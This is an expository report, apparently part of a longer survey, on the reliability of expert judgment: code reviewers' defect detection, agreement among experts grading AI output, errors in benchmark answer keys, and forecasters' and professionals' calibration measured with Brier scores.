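More recent experiments have mostly measured things other than the number of defects found. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The researchers randomly labeled each author as junior or senior and as having used AI or not. The engineers rated the same code slightly higher when they thought a senior colleague had written it, while the AI label had no detectable effect. The study measured ratings and the number of comments rather than bugs found. Some engineers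 left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

Little is known about how many defects professionals find with the help of current models. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials designed around review time. Reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written fixes, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments on security and AI help mostly concerned writing new code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of whether AI-written changes make reviewers tired or too trusting. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cited a controlled study with the same findings as Tufano and colleagues' to warn against trusting AI reviews too much.

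### How much each extra reviewer adds

The researchers who hired the 30 developers concluded that finding a vulnerability can take several reviewers, which may make manual review impractical, according to Braz and colleagues. The number needed depends on how difficult the defects are. If each reviewer has a chance p of finding a defect, and k reviewers work independently, then:

chance that at least one finds it = 1 − (1 − p)^k

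A defect counts as found here if at least one reviewer reports it; a later section covers majority voting. If each reviewer has a 35 percent chance of detecting any given defect, five reviewers working independently miss 12 percent of defects (0.65⁵) and find 88 percent. Extra reviewers add much less if half the defects are easy, with a 65 percent chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 5 percent chance. One reviewer still finds 35 percent on average, but five find only about 61 percent.

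| Reviewers | All defects alike (35%) | Easy defects (65%) | Hard defects (5%) | Easy and hard together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% | 5% | 35% |
| 2 | 58% | 88% | 10% | 49% |
| 3 | 73% | 96% | 14% | 55% |
| 5 | 88% | 99% | 23% | 61% |
| 10 | 99% | 100% | 40% | 70% |

Five reviewers find only 61 percent of the mixed defects, because after the first few, each new reviewer mostly finds the easy ones again. Matching the 88 percent would take 29 reviewers.

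The same thing happens with the rates from the 2021 experiment. Applying the formula to the average of 65 and 21 percent gives an estimate that five reviewers would find 94 percent of such flaws. Applying it to each flaw separately gives 99 percent for SQL injection and 70 percent for the missing quantity check, an average of 85 percent.

This error comes from averaging over defects that differ in difficulty, not from differences in skill between reviewers. If an employer picks reviewers at random and they work separately, the formula is correct for each defect as long as p is the average chance of finding it across all the reviewers the employer could have picked. However, reviewers who trained together or start from the same AI review are likely to miss the same things, so even the lower figures may be too high for them.

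AI reviewers' detection rates can also vary greatly from one defect to another. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on bugs that broke a convention of a specialised field, such as how to calculate an insurance premium for part of a year, where the convention could not be worked out from the code alone. Detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the bug, and repeating the review does not help with bugs that the reviewer never finds.

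Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each one independently flags 5 percent of defect-free files, five of them together will flag 23 percent.

Adding reviewers therefore works well for defects that each person has a fair chance of finding, but helps little with defects that nearly everyone misses. One reviewer with a 30 percent chance of finding a defect is about as likely to find it as a group of seven who each have a 5 percent chance. If reviewers know the flaw but aren't looking for it, as with many who missed the SQL injection, an instruction to look for security problems may be enough. If they don't know it, the employer needs someone with different knowledge, or an automated test. An employer can identify the defects that need these measures by recording the detection rate for each planted defect as well as for each reviewer.

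## How well experts agree when they grade AI output

AI developers pay experts to grade what their models produce. Researchers have measured how often these graders agree on tasks ranging from checking a number in a spreadsheet to judging a reply to a suicidal person. Graders agree less when they have to decide for themselves what a good answer is.

### Rubrics that state the right answer

Graders agree almost perfectly when they only have to compare work with a stated answer. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, such as using maps and elevation data to choose council buildings for solar panels. The tasks average 71 pass-or-fail criteria each, which state the value or feature the grader should find. For 50 of the tasks, three experts in the field independently graded the same piece of AI work without knowing which model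 had produced it. Any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8 percent of the time.

The experts graded only the more important criteria, so they might agree less on minor points of formatting. But agreement was high mainly because other people had already made the hard judgments. A professional spent three to eight hours on each task, solving it and writing the rubric, and a second person with the same job reviewed the result. If both overlooked a wrong value in the rubric, all three graders could fail a correct piece of work and still agree perfectly. The graders saw the task's source files, so they might have noticed some of these mistakes, but their agreement isn't evidence that they did.

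### A step-by-step safety rubric

Clinicians can also agree fairly well on a more delicate question if it is broken into small steps. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley et al., 2026) describes a test of whether chatbots respond safely to users who may be suicidal. A language model plays the user, and the grader rates the conversation on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and guided the user to human help.

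These ratings come from the grader's answers to up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about specific failures. Within each dimension, the questions about the most harmful failures come first. If the grader finds a failure, its severity determines the rating, and the grader moves on to the next dimension. A chatbot gets the top rating only if the grader has gone through every question and found no failure.

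Belli and colleagues cite a validation study in which clinicians who had calibrated their ratings together reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. They say the question-by-question format made clinicians more consistent. Most of the team works for Spring Health, a mental health company, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

### Comparing professional work

For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, experts instead compared whole pieces of work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The tasks came from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering. Graders from the relevant occupation saw a request and ranked two or more unlabelled responses to it, one from a human professional and the others from AI models.

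Two graders agreed 70.8 percent of the time, with half agreement counted when one called a tie and the other had a preference. Random choices between two responses would agree half the time. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so haste is probably not the main reason they disagreed. The graders could consider style and layout as well as correctness, and two careful people can weigh these differently.

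Agreement was highest for the weakest models, because their work was easier to tell from a professional's. The tests used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the 70.8 percent agreement rate may not apply to current models. Experts would probably agree less when a model's work is about as good as a professional's, and more when it is clearly better.

Disagreement on single comparisons matters less when the aim is to rank models. Each model produced three responses to each of 220 tasks, and three people graded each response, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Random differences between graders mostly cancel out over that many comparisons, though a preference that all graders share, such as for attractive slides, does not. Each comparison takes over an hour, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. An automated grader based on GPT-5 was much cheaper and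 agreed with the experts 65.7 percent of the time, but it agreed with them less about OpenAI's own stronger models.

### Physicians grading health answers

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, tests how well models answer health questions. Physicians judged whether each answer met a given criterion, such as whether it told the user to seek emergency care. HealthBench's developers reported that agreement between physicians ranged from 55 to 75 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed the grades and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, which seems to imply higher agreement.

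The two figures are compatible if the lower one gives equal weight to agreement on passes and agreement on fails. About 77 percent of the grades were passes, and two physicians who graded the same case disagreed in about 22 percent of cases. Both therefore passed the answer in about 66 percent of cases, and both failed it in about 12 percent. The formulas for positive and negative agreement in the section on measures give 86 percent agreement on passes but only 52 percent on fails. These average 69 percent, which is within HealthBench's range.

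When one physician failed an answer, a second physician failed it only about half the time. This figure matters more than the overall rate to a developer who relies on one physician to catch bad medical advice. Physicians grading at random would have disagreed on about 35 percent of cases, so the actual physicians beat chance by only about as much as the two NeurIPS committees did.

### Where the variation in HealthBench comes from

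As the first section reported, Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4 percent of the variation in grades to the physician and leave 81.8 percent unexplained. The other 15.8 percent comes from the criterion, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. This doesn't show that badly written criteria cause much of the disagreement, since differences between criteria explained at most 6.9 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

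The unexplained share mixes noise with real differences between good and bad answers, but the disagreement rate makes it possible to separate them roughly. For yes-or-no grades of the same case, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0:

disagreement rate = 2 × (leniency variance + pattern and occasion noise²)

With a disagreement rate of 0.22 and a leniency variance of 0.0043, pattern and occasion noise have a combined variance of about 0.106. The remaining 0.042 of the unexplained variance comes from differences between answers that physicians agree on.

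| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's general leniency | 0.004 | 2% |
| Which criterion they graded | 0.029 | 16% |
| Differences between answers that physicians agree on | 0.042 | 23% |
| Pattern and occasion noise | 0.106 | 58% |

If every physician were equally lenient, the disagreement rate would fall only from 22 to about 21 percent. This is why removing the seven outlying physicians barely changed the rate. An employer who screened graders by how often they passed answers would barely reduce disagreement.

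Two physicians can be equally lenient and still differ in accuracy. The less accurate one's extra mistakes would count as pattern and occasion noise, which makes up more than half of the variance. Much of that noise could come from a few poor graders, or it could be spread across all of them, and the only way to tell would be to have them grade cases with known answers.

Missing information explains a small part of the disagreement. For some of the questions, physicians had separately agreed on whether the question lacked important context or involved real medical uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4 percent when the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain.

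One possible reason is that graders assume different details when a question leaves them out. If someone asks whether a dose is safe without giving the patient's age, one physician may imagine a child and another an adult. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest adding the missing details to test cases. This should help only a little, because these labels explained about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. The criteria may also explain part of the link. Graders disagreed most, on 30 percent of cases, about whether the AI had sought enough context, and the criteria that test this probably apply mainly to vague questions.

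### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists graded 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples. They then separately scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

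The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limits) to 0.295 for active listening. The average of all three psychiatrists' scores had an ICC of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the quality being rated.

The three psychiatrists disagreed more about some of the most dangerous situations. On average, a psychiatrist's score was 0.60 points from the mean of the three for replies to people with suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for replies about self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, but in their data the average for replies that might reinforce hallucinations was also 0.60. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only about 0.14 points, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

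The graders' overall strictness mattered much more here than in HealthBench. The most lenient psychiatrist, Expert A, gave a higher score than the strictest, Expert C, in 52 percent of comparisons and a lower one in 15 percent. On boundaries, Expert A averaged 3.8 and Expert C averaged 2.1. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. The five-point scale is probably part of the reason, because it left each psychiatrist to decide what a 2 or a 4 meant, whereas HealthBench graders judged whether an answer met a specific criterion.

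In interviews after the grading, the psychiatrists explained their scores. Expert C gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot said explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the chatbot did not claim to provide therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might not achieve this. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances.

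Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent but incompatible clinical approaches. If they are right, averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. Expert B told them that no objective test exists for a good response. The researchers also doubt that more calibration would help, because it might pressure experts to conform.

The evidence for this explanation is strongest for boundaries. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A scored 4, and the standards they described in the interviews would produce that pattern. The evidence is weaker for the other qualities. People can find coherent reasons for scores they have already given, and each psychiatrist graded each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same reply differently a second time.

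There is also a problem with how Jafari and colleagues interpret the harm scores. They say Expert C's high harm scores show that C thought the replies were more dangerous than the other experts did, but they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale. If that applied to harm, C thought the replies were safer than the other experts did, and C's overall approach differed from the one they describe.

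### Whether better rubrics and calibration solve the problem

The studies report different measures, so their figures are hard to compare. HealthBench physicians gave the same grade more often than GDPval graders (78 percent against 71), but they would also be expected to agree more often by chance. The table puts the results on roughly the same scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures for GDPval and HealthBench are estimates from the published agreement rates, and the psychiatrists' figures are intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs).

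| Study | What the experts had to do | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Check work against stated answers | 0.996 |
| Belli and colleagues | Answer narrow questions about safety failures | 0.77 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Choose the better piece of work | At most 0.42 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Decide whether an answer meets a criterion | About 0.38 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Score replies from 1 to 5 on broad qualities | 0.09 to 0.30 |

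Belli and colleagues found much higher agreement among clinicians judging replies to suicidal users, a subject on which the psychiatrists disagreed a lot. One of the study's five dimensions is whether the chatbot reminds users of AI's limits, which is close to what Experts A and C disagreed about. A better rubric might have been all the psychiatrists needed, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

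A rubric can produce agreement by settling a dispute in advance. If the instructions say that a chatbot must identify itself as an AI, an expert can apply that rule correctly while still thinking it is too strict. Detailed rubrics can therefore make clinicians consistent even when they disagree about what the rubric should require. Spring Health invited public comments on its test for 60 days, which is a reasonable way to expose such choices to criticism, although it can't show that the final choices were right.

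Which expert counts as reliable depends on the standard. Expert A would fail a test if the standard for boundaries is an explicit statement that the chatbot is an AI, and Expert C would fail if suggesting professional help is enough. As with peer reviewers, an employer has to choose a standard before testing either expert.

The two studies are also far from a controlled comparison. They used different clinicians, and one group judged the safety of whole conversations while the other scored single replies on many qualities. A better test would have the same clinicians grade the same replies twice, once on five-point scales and once with narrow yes-or-no questions.

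Evidence from counselling suggests that a short calibration session does little to improve agreement. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, asked 15 counselling experts who had received no calibration to rate 18 simulated sessions between an AI counsellor and an AI client. On four of the five scales, the single-rater ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26, about the same as for the psychiatrists who had spent 90 minutes on calibration. Kiuchi and colleagues note that formal training in the method they adapted takes about 40 hours, and that even after it raters agree only fairly well on some scales.

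The ICC was 0.03 on the fifth scale, which rated how well the counsellor responded when a client argued against changing. The simulated clients hardly ever did this, so the experts had almost nothing to judge, and calibration would not have helped much. As with the vague questions in HealthBench, the low agreement was partly due to the test material.

Averaging the raters' scores improved reliability on the other four scales. Kiuchi and colleagues report ICCs of 0.79 to 0.84 for the average rating, which match what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for 15 raters. A typical session had only nine, for which the formula gives 0.69 to 0.76. An average of nine ratings is still far more reliable than a single rating, but nine raters per conversation would be expensive for a developer with thousands of conversations to grade.

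AI graders can be more consistent than people and still apply a different standard. Kiuchi and colleagues had four AI systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rate the same sessions three times each. On some scales, the systems repeated their own scores almost exactly. But all four rated overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale. They often rewarded a respectful tone and quick planning where the experts saw shallow responses to the client's feelings. The sessions came from 2024 models, so they show little about how well current chatbots counsel people.

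Experts using the same rubric can still disagree if it leaves them too much discretion. In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), two medical reviewers used the same dimensions to score 75 packages of instructions and code that help AI systems do medical research. Their scores had an ICC of 0.30, and they disagreed about whether to release 48 of the packages, including all 15 for academic writing but only one of the 15 for designing studies. One "reviewer" was two people who had divided the packages between them, which may have added to the disagreement.

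Averaging scores across a rubric can hide differences like these. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement separately for each quality before deciding whether to average the scores. Where agreement is poor, they suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and keeping their scores separate. They also suggest closer human oversight when experts disagree about a reply. This makes sense for a crisis service, where a reply that one of three psychiatrists considers dangerous deserves attention even if its average score is good.

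### Benchmark errors that experts missed

Experts usually write and review the answer keys and tests that benchmarks rely on, but later audits have found many errors.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by mathematicians. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42 percent of all the problems. The share with wrong final answers may have been lower, because a problem can contain an error and still have a correct final answer. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

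SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and automated tests decide whether a model has solved each one. OpenAI hired professional developers to screen the problems for unfair tests. In February 2026, however, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

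That is 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, even if all the others are sound. OpenAI looked where errors were most likely, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the full set. A strong model's repeated failure on a problem can mean that the test is wrong, so checking such problems is an efficient way to find errors. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems, also found errors.

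Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult academic questions written by specialists. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, audited its text-only chemistry and biology questions in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025). It found published evidence that directly conflicted with the official answer to about 29 percent of them. Some of those answers may still be right, because published papers can be wrong too. According to FutureHouse, the exam's reviewers did not have to check an answer's full justification if that would take more than five minutes. Reviewers can notice bad wording in that time, but they can rarely work through a research-level problem and find an error in its answer.

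## Checking forecasts and stated confidence against outcomes

Researchers can check a forecast by waiting to see whether the event happens, so they do not need an answer key. If forecasters state probabilities, researchers can check how well the forecasters judge their own uncertainty as well as how often they are right. Researchers can do the same with physicians who state their confidence in a diagnosis, provided a trusted answer eventually becomes available.

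### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often she is right. If she is well calibrated, the events she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

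Suppose two forecasters assess the same ten events, and five of them happen.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Bold | 100% for five, 0% for the other five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the other five | 0.20 |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts give no hint of which events will happen. The bold one is overconfident, since he was certain every time and wrong twice, but his forecasts are much more useful. A standard formula, which Mandel and Barnes (2014) use in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, separates the two qualities:

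Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is the share that happened times the share that didn't, or 0.25 here. Discrimination measures how far the forecaster's groups of events differ from the overall rate. The events the bold forecaster called certain happened 80 percent of the time, and those he called impossible happened 20 percent of the time. Both rates are 30 points from the overall 50 percent, so his discrimination is 0.3², or 0.09. His stated probabilities were 20 points too extreme in both groups, so his miscalibration is 0.2², or 0.04. His score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.20. The cautious forecaster has zero discrimination and zero miscalibration, which leaves a score of 0.25.

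An employer who knew the bold forecaster's habits could read his 100 percent as 80 and his 0 percent as 20, which would lower his score to 0.16. The cautious forecaster's score can't be improved this way, so an employer who chose between them on calibration alone would pick the wrong person.

Brier scores come in two versions that are easy to confuse. Tournament organisers often add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) define the doubled version but give a correct 60 percent forecast a score of 0.16, when the two terms add up to 0.32.

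### Tetlock's study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. According to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts over almost 20 years to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience.

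The experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Anyone could have beaten them by applying a simple rule that the recent past would continue, and more elaborate statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Their knowledge did help, since they did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

The experts did no better in their own field than outside it, and those with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer. Their style of thinking did distinguish them. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms for people who explain everything by one big idea (hedgehogs) and people who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ones (foxes). Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by 59 percent of the amount the rules of probability required, compared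 with 19 percent for hedgehogs.

The average result for specialists may hide two opposite effects. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, foxes who specialized in a field forecast it better than foxes who didn't. But hedgehogs made notably weak long-range forecasts in their own field, according to CXO Advisory's summary of the book. Knowing more may have given the hedgehogs more material to defend their big idea.

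An employer choosing among experts would learn more from their scored forecasts than from whether they think like foxes. Even the best foxes' forecasts explained only about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes. Foxes also overestimated probabilities more than the average expert when Tetlock split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average expert's added up to 1.58 and the foxes' to 2.09.

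Tetlock's study probably understates what experts can do when they try hard. Tetlock promised them anonymity, and there were no public winners or losers. Collins suspects that many of the experts answered without much thought. Tetlock and his colleagues acknowledge that he had not designed the study to encourage people to do their best.

### How long the best forecasters' lead lasted

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of online volunteers and collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

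At the end of each year, the project picked the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. In the second year there were five teams of 12. Mellers and colleagues explain that this also tested whether the top forecasters were skilled or lucky. If they had mostly been lucky, they should have fallen back towards the average the next year, but as a group they stayed far ahead.

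Tetlock and colleagues report that superforecasters as a group showed "no regression toward the mean" from one year to the next, but this was not true of every member. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, citing Tetlock's later book, reports that about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status the following year. Among all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65.

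That correlation can be read like an intraclass correlation (ICC). If the scores were equally reliable in both years, lasting differences between people accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in a year's scores, and luck and temporary influences accounted for the other 35 percent. If scores also followed a bell curve, a typical member of the top 2 percent would drop to about the 94th percentile the next year, and only about a quarter of the group would make the top 2 percent again.

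The actual superforecasters did much better than that. The project may have used a looser rule for keeping the title than for earning it, or the elite teams may have made their members more accurate. Nobody can tell how much the teams helped, because the project retested its best forecasters only after putting them on elite teams and calling them superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues say they don't yet know how well superforecasters would have done without the label.

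For anyone choosing experts, the 0.65 is more useful than the fame of the top 2 percent. A year of scored forecasts reveals a lot about a person's skill, but whoever comes first was probably also lucky, so a second round of scoring would show which leaders to rely on. These records were also unusually long. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which found forecasting skill "surprisingly consistent over time", drew on more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines skill as strong performance across many questions and notes that researchers usually adjust scores for question difficulty.

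The project's success is weaker evidence about individuals than people often assume, because a team's success against professional analysts doesn't show that any one member would beat them. According to AI Impacts, the project's forecasts beat those of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30 percent. But *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* credits the project's best method of combining forecasts with a result often attributed to superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that their combining method improved accuracy by 35 percent over simple averaging, while training and teamwork each added about 10 percent.

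### Forecasts of AI progress

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked panels of experts and superforecasters about AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If the median is too low, at least half the experts erred in the same direction, and adding more experts of the same kind would not remove this bias.

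*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and past records offer little reason to trust them. AI Impacts notes that accuracy in Tetlock's first study fell towards chance for events five years away. Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting political events that were mostly less than a year or two away.

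### Confidence among physicians, lawyers and analysts

Many experts have to say how sure they are. Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who do this accurately. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, which Tetlock and colleagues compare to weather forecasters' overconfidence.

Physicians have a worse record. In one online experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received the information in stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test results, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 along the way.

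| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (out of 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

The exact degree of overconfidence is uncertain because a rating of 6.4 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean a physician expected to be right 64 percent of the time. But accuracy fell by nearly 50 percentage points while confidence barely changed. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so they were less likely to discover their mistakes.

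Four cases are a small sample of medicine, but other research supports the same conclusion. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, 33 of which analysed calibration. It found little evidence that clinicians were well calibrated, though some studies found underconfidence rather than overconfidence. Greater experience did not reliably help. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, most of which used written cases. In one study, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

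In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked trial lawyers across the United States for their minimum goal in a case due for trial and the probability of achieving it. After the cases ended, the researchers compared the goals of 481 lawyers with the results. The lawyers had given themselves a 64 percent chance on average, and 57 percent met their goals.

The errors at both ends of the confidence range were larger than the average gap of seven points. Lawyers who put their chances at 45 percent or less gave an average estimate of 27 percent, but 48 percent of them succeeded. Those who were 86 to 100 percent sure succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Confidence was about 60 points or more higher in the second group, but the success rate was only 22 points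 higher, so the lawyers' confidence was somewhat informative, but much less than their estimates implied.

Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than the rest. Asking lawyers, before they gave a probability, to list reasons they might fail did not reduce their overconfidence either. The study lost many cases, mainly because courts postponed the trials, so its figures may not apply to the slowest and most complicated disputes.

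Mandel and Barnes found the opposite problem among intelligence analysts. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in the Canadian government had written over about six years, mostly on the Middle East and Africa. Outside experts determined what had happened. The forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent 94 percent of the time, and the Brier score was:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The last term, miscalibration, is small, and most of it came from underconfidence. The analysts' probabilities were typically about 13 percentage points from the rates at which the events occurred. Mandel and Barnes cut this gap to under 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

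These results reflect the organisation's performance more than that of 15 individuals, because managers reviewed each forecast and colleagues often contributed. Some forecasts were too vague to score. When Mandel and Barnes counted those without a numerical probability as 50 percent, the Brier score rose only to 0.097, so leaving them out does not explain the good result.

### Feedback, incentives and hard questions

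The speed and clarity of feedback probably explain part of these differences. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow learns within a day whether it rained, with little room for dispute. She can count how often it rained after her 70 percent forecasts and adjust. Fast, clear feedback is also one of the conditions under which experience builds skill.

Physicians often never learn that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient recovers anyway or goes to someone else. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that clinicians who hear nothing may act as if they were right. Lawyers learn how their cases end, but only after months, and by then they may remember their goals as lower than they were. In Goodman-Delahunty's follow-up interviews, 66 percent of lawyers said they had met their minimum goal, although only 57 percent had. Lawyers who remember succeeding 66 percent of the time have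 little reason to doubt a forecast of 64 percent. Two thirds of those who fell short were also pleased with the outcome.

The analysts don't fit this explanation, because they were well calibrated even though, as Mandel and Barnes note, intelligence organisations seldom check how accurate their forecasts were. Mandel and Barnes think accountability may have taken the place of feedback, since analysts must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. Incentives may matter too. A lawyer has to appear confident to attract clients, while an analyst who sounds too certain risks an embarrassing failure. No study gave the same questions to all these professions, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from feedback, incentives or the difficulty of the work.

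Question difficulty is a serious alternative explanation for findings of overconfidence, because the choice of questions can make a well-calibrated expert look overconfident. Suppose a physician sees 90 ordinary cases and diagnoses 90 percent of them correctly, then sees 10 misleading ones and diagnoses 30 percent correctly. If she can't tell the two kinds apart, she should say she is 84 percent sure of every diagnosis, because she is right in 84 of the 100 cases. A researcher who tested her only on the misleading cases would find her overconfident by 54 percentage points, and one who tested her only on the ordinary cases would find her underconfident by 6.

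This objection is reasonable for the experiment with the internists, who got nearly half of even the easier cases wrong. They may be much better calibrated over a normal week of patients. Collins reports a similar complaint about Tetlock's study from the economist Bryan Caplan, who says that hard questions with only three plausible answers made random guessing look good. But the statistical rules were tested on the same questions as the experts and still did better. The lawyers answered questions about their own cases, which nobody had picked to be misleading, though easy disputes may have settled before they could enter the study.

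The same objection could explain away the analysts' success. They decided what to forecast, and many of their statements may have been safe, such as that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. As a *Policy Options* article on the study points out, it is hard to be overconfident when nearly all your answers are right. However, the analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts than on easier ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study of 3,622 intelligence forecasts, found no evidence that easy topics explained the skill. A comparison with a rule that always predicts no change is still missing, and it matters because such a rule was more accurate than Tetlock's experts.

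The choice of questions also makes it risky to compare Brier scores from different studies. According to AI Impacts, the best superforecaster scored 0.14 on the doubled scale, or 0.07 on the ordinary scale. That almost equals the Canadian analysts' average, but it doesn't follow that a typical analyst forecasts as well as the best of several thousand volunteers.

### When confidence can decide which cases need a second judge

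An employer who can't afford two experts for every case could ask the first expert how sure they are and send only the doubtful cases to a second. This works only if mistakes are concentrated in the cases experts doubt, which good average calibration doesn't guarantee. The physician who was 84 percent sure of everything was perfectly calibrated over her 100 cases, but nobody could have used her confidence to pick out the misleading ones, because it was the same for every case.

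A simple check is to compare the share of cases experts send for a second opinion with the share of their errors those cases contain. In Elmore's breast biopsy study, pathologists wanted a second opinion on 36 percent of readings, and those readings contained about 54 percent of their disagreements with the panel. A random 36 percent of readings would have contained only about 36 percent of the disagreements.

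The lawyers' confidence would have been less useful. Suppose a firm had asked a second lawyer to look at every case except the 55 in which the first was at least 86 percent sure of success. Those 55 made up 11 percent of the cases and contained about 8 percent of the failures, only slightly less than the 11 percent expected if the firm had skipped the same number of cases at random.

If errors are concentrated enough, the next decision is where to set the threshold. A second judgment is worth buying when:

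chance of error × share of errors the second judge corrects × cost of an error > cost of the second judgment

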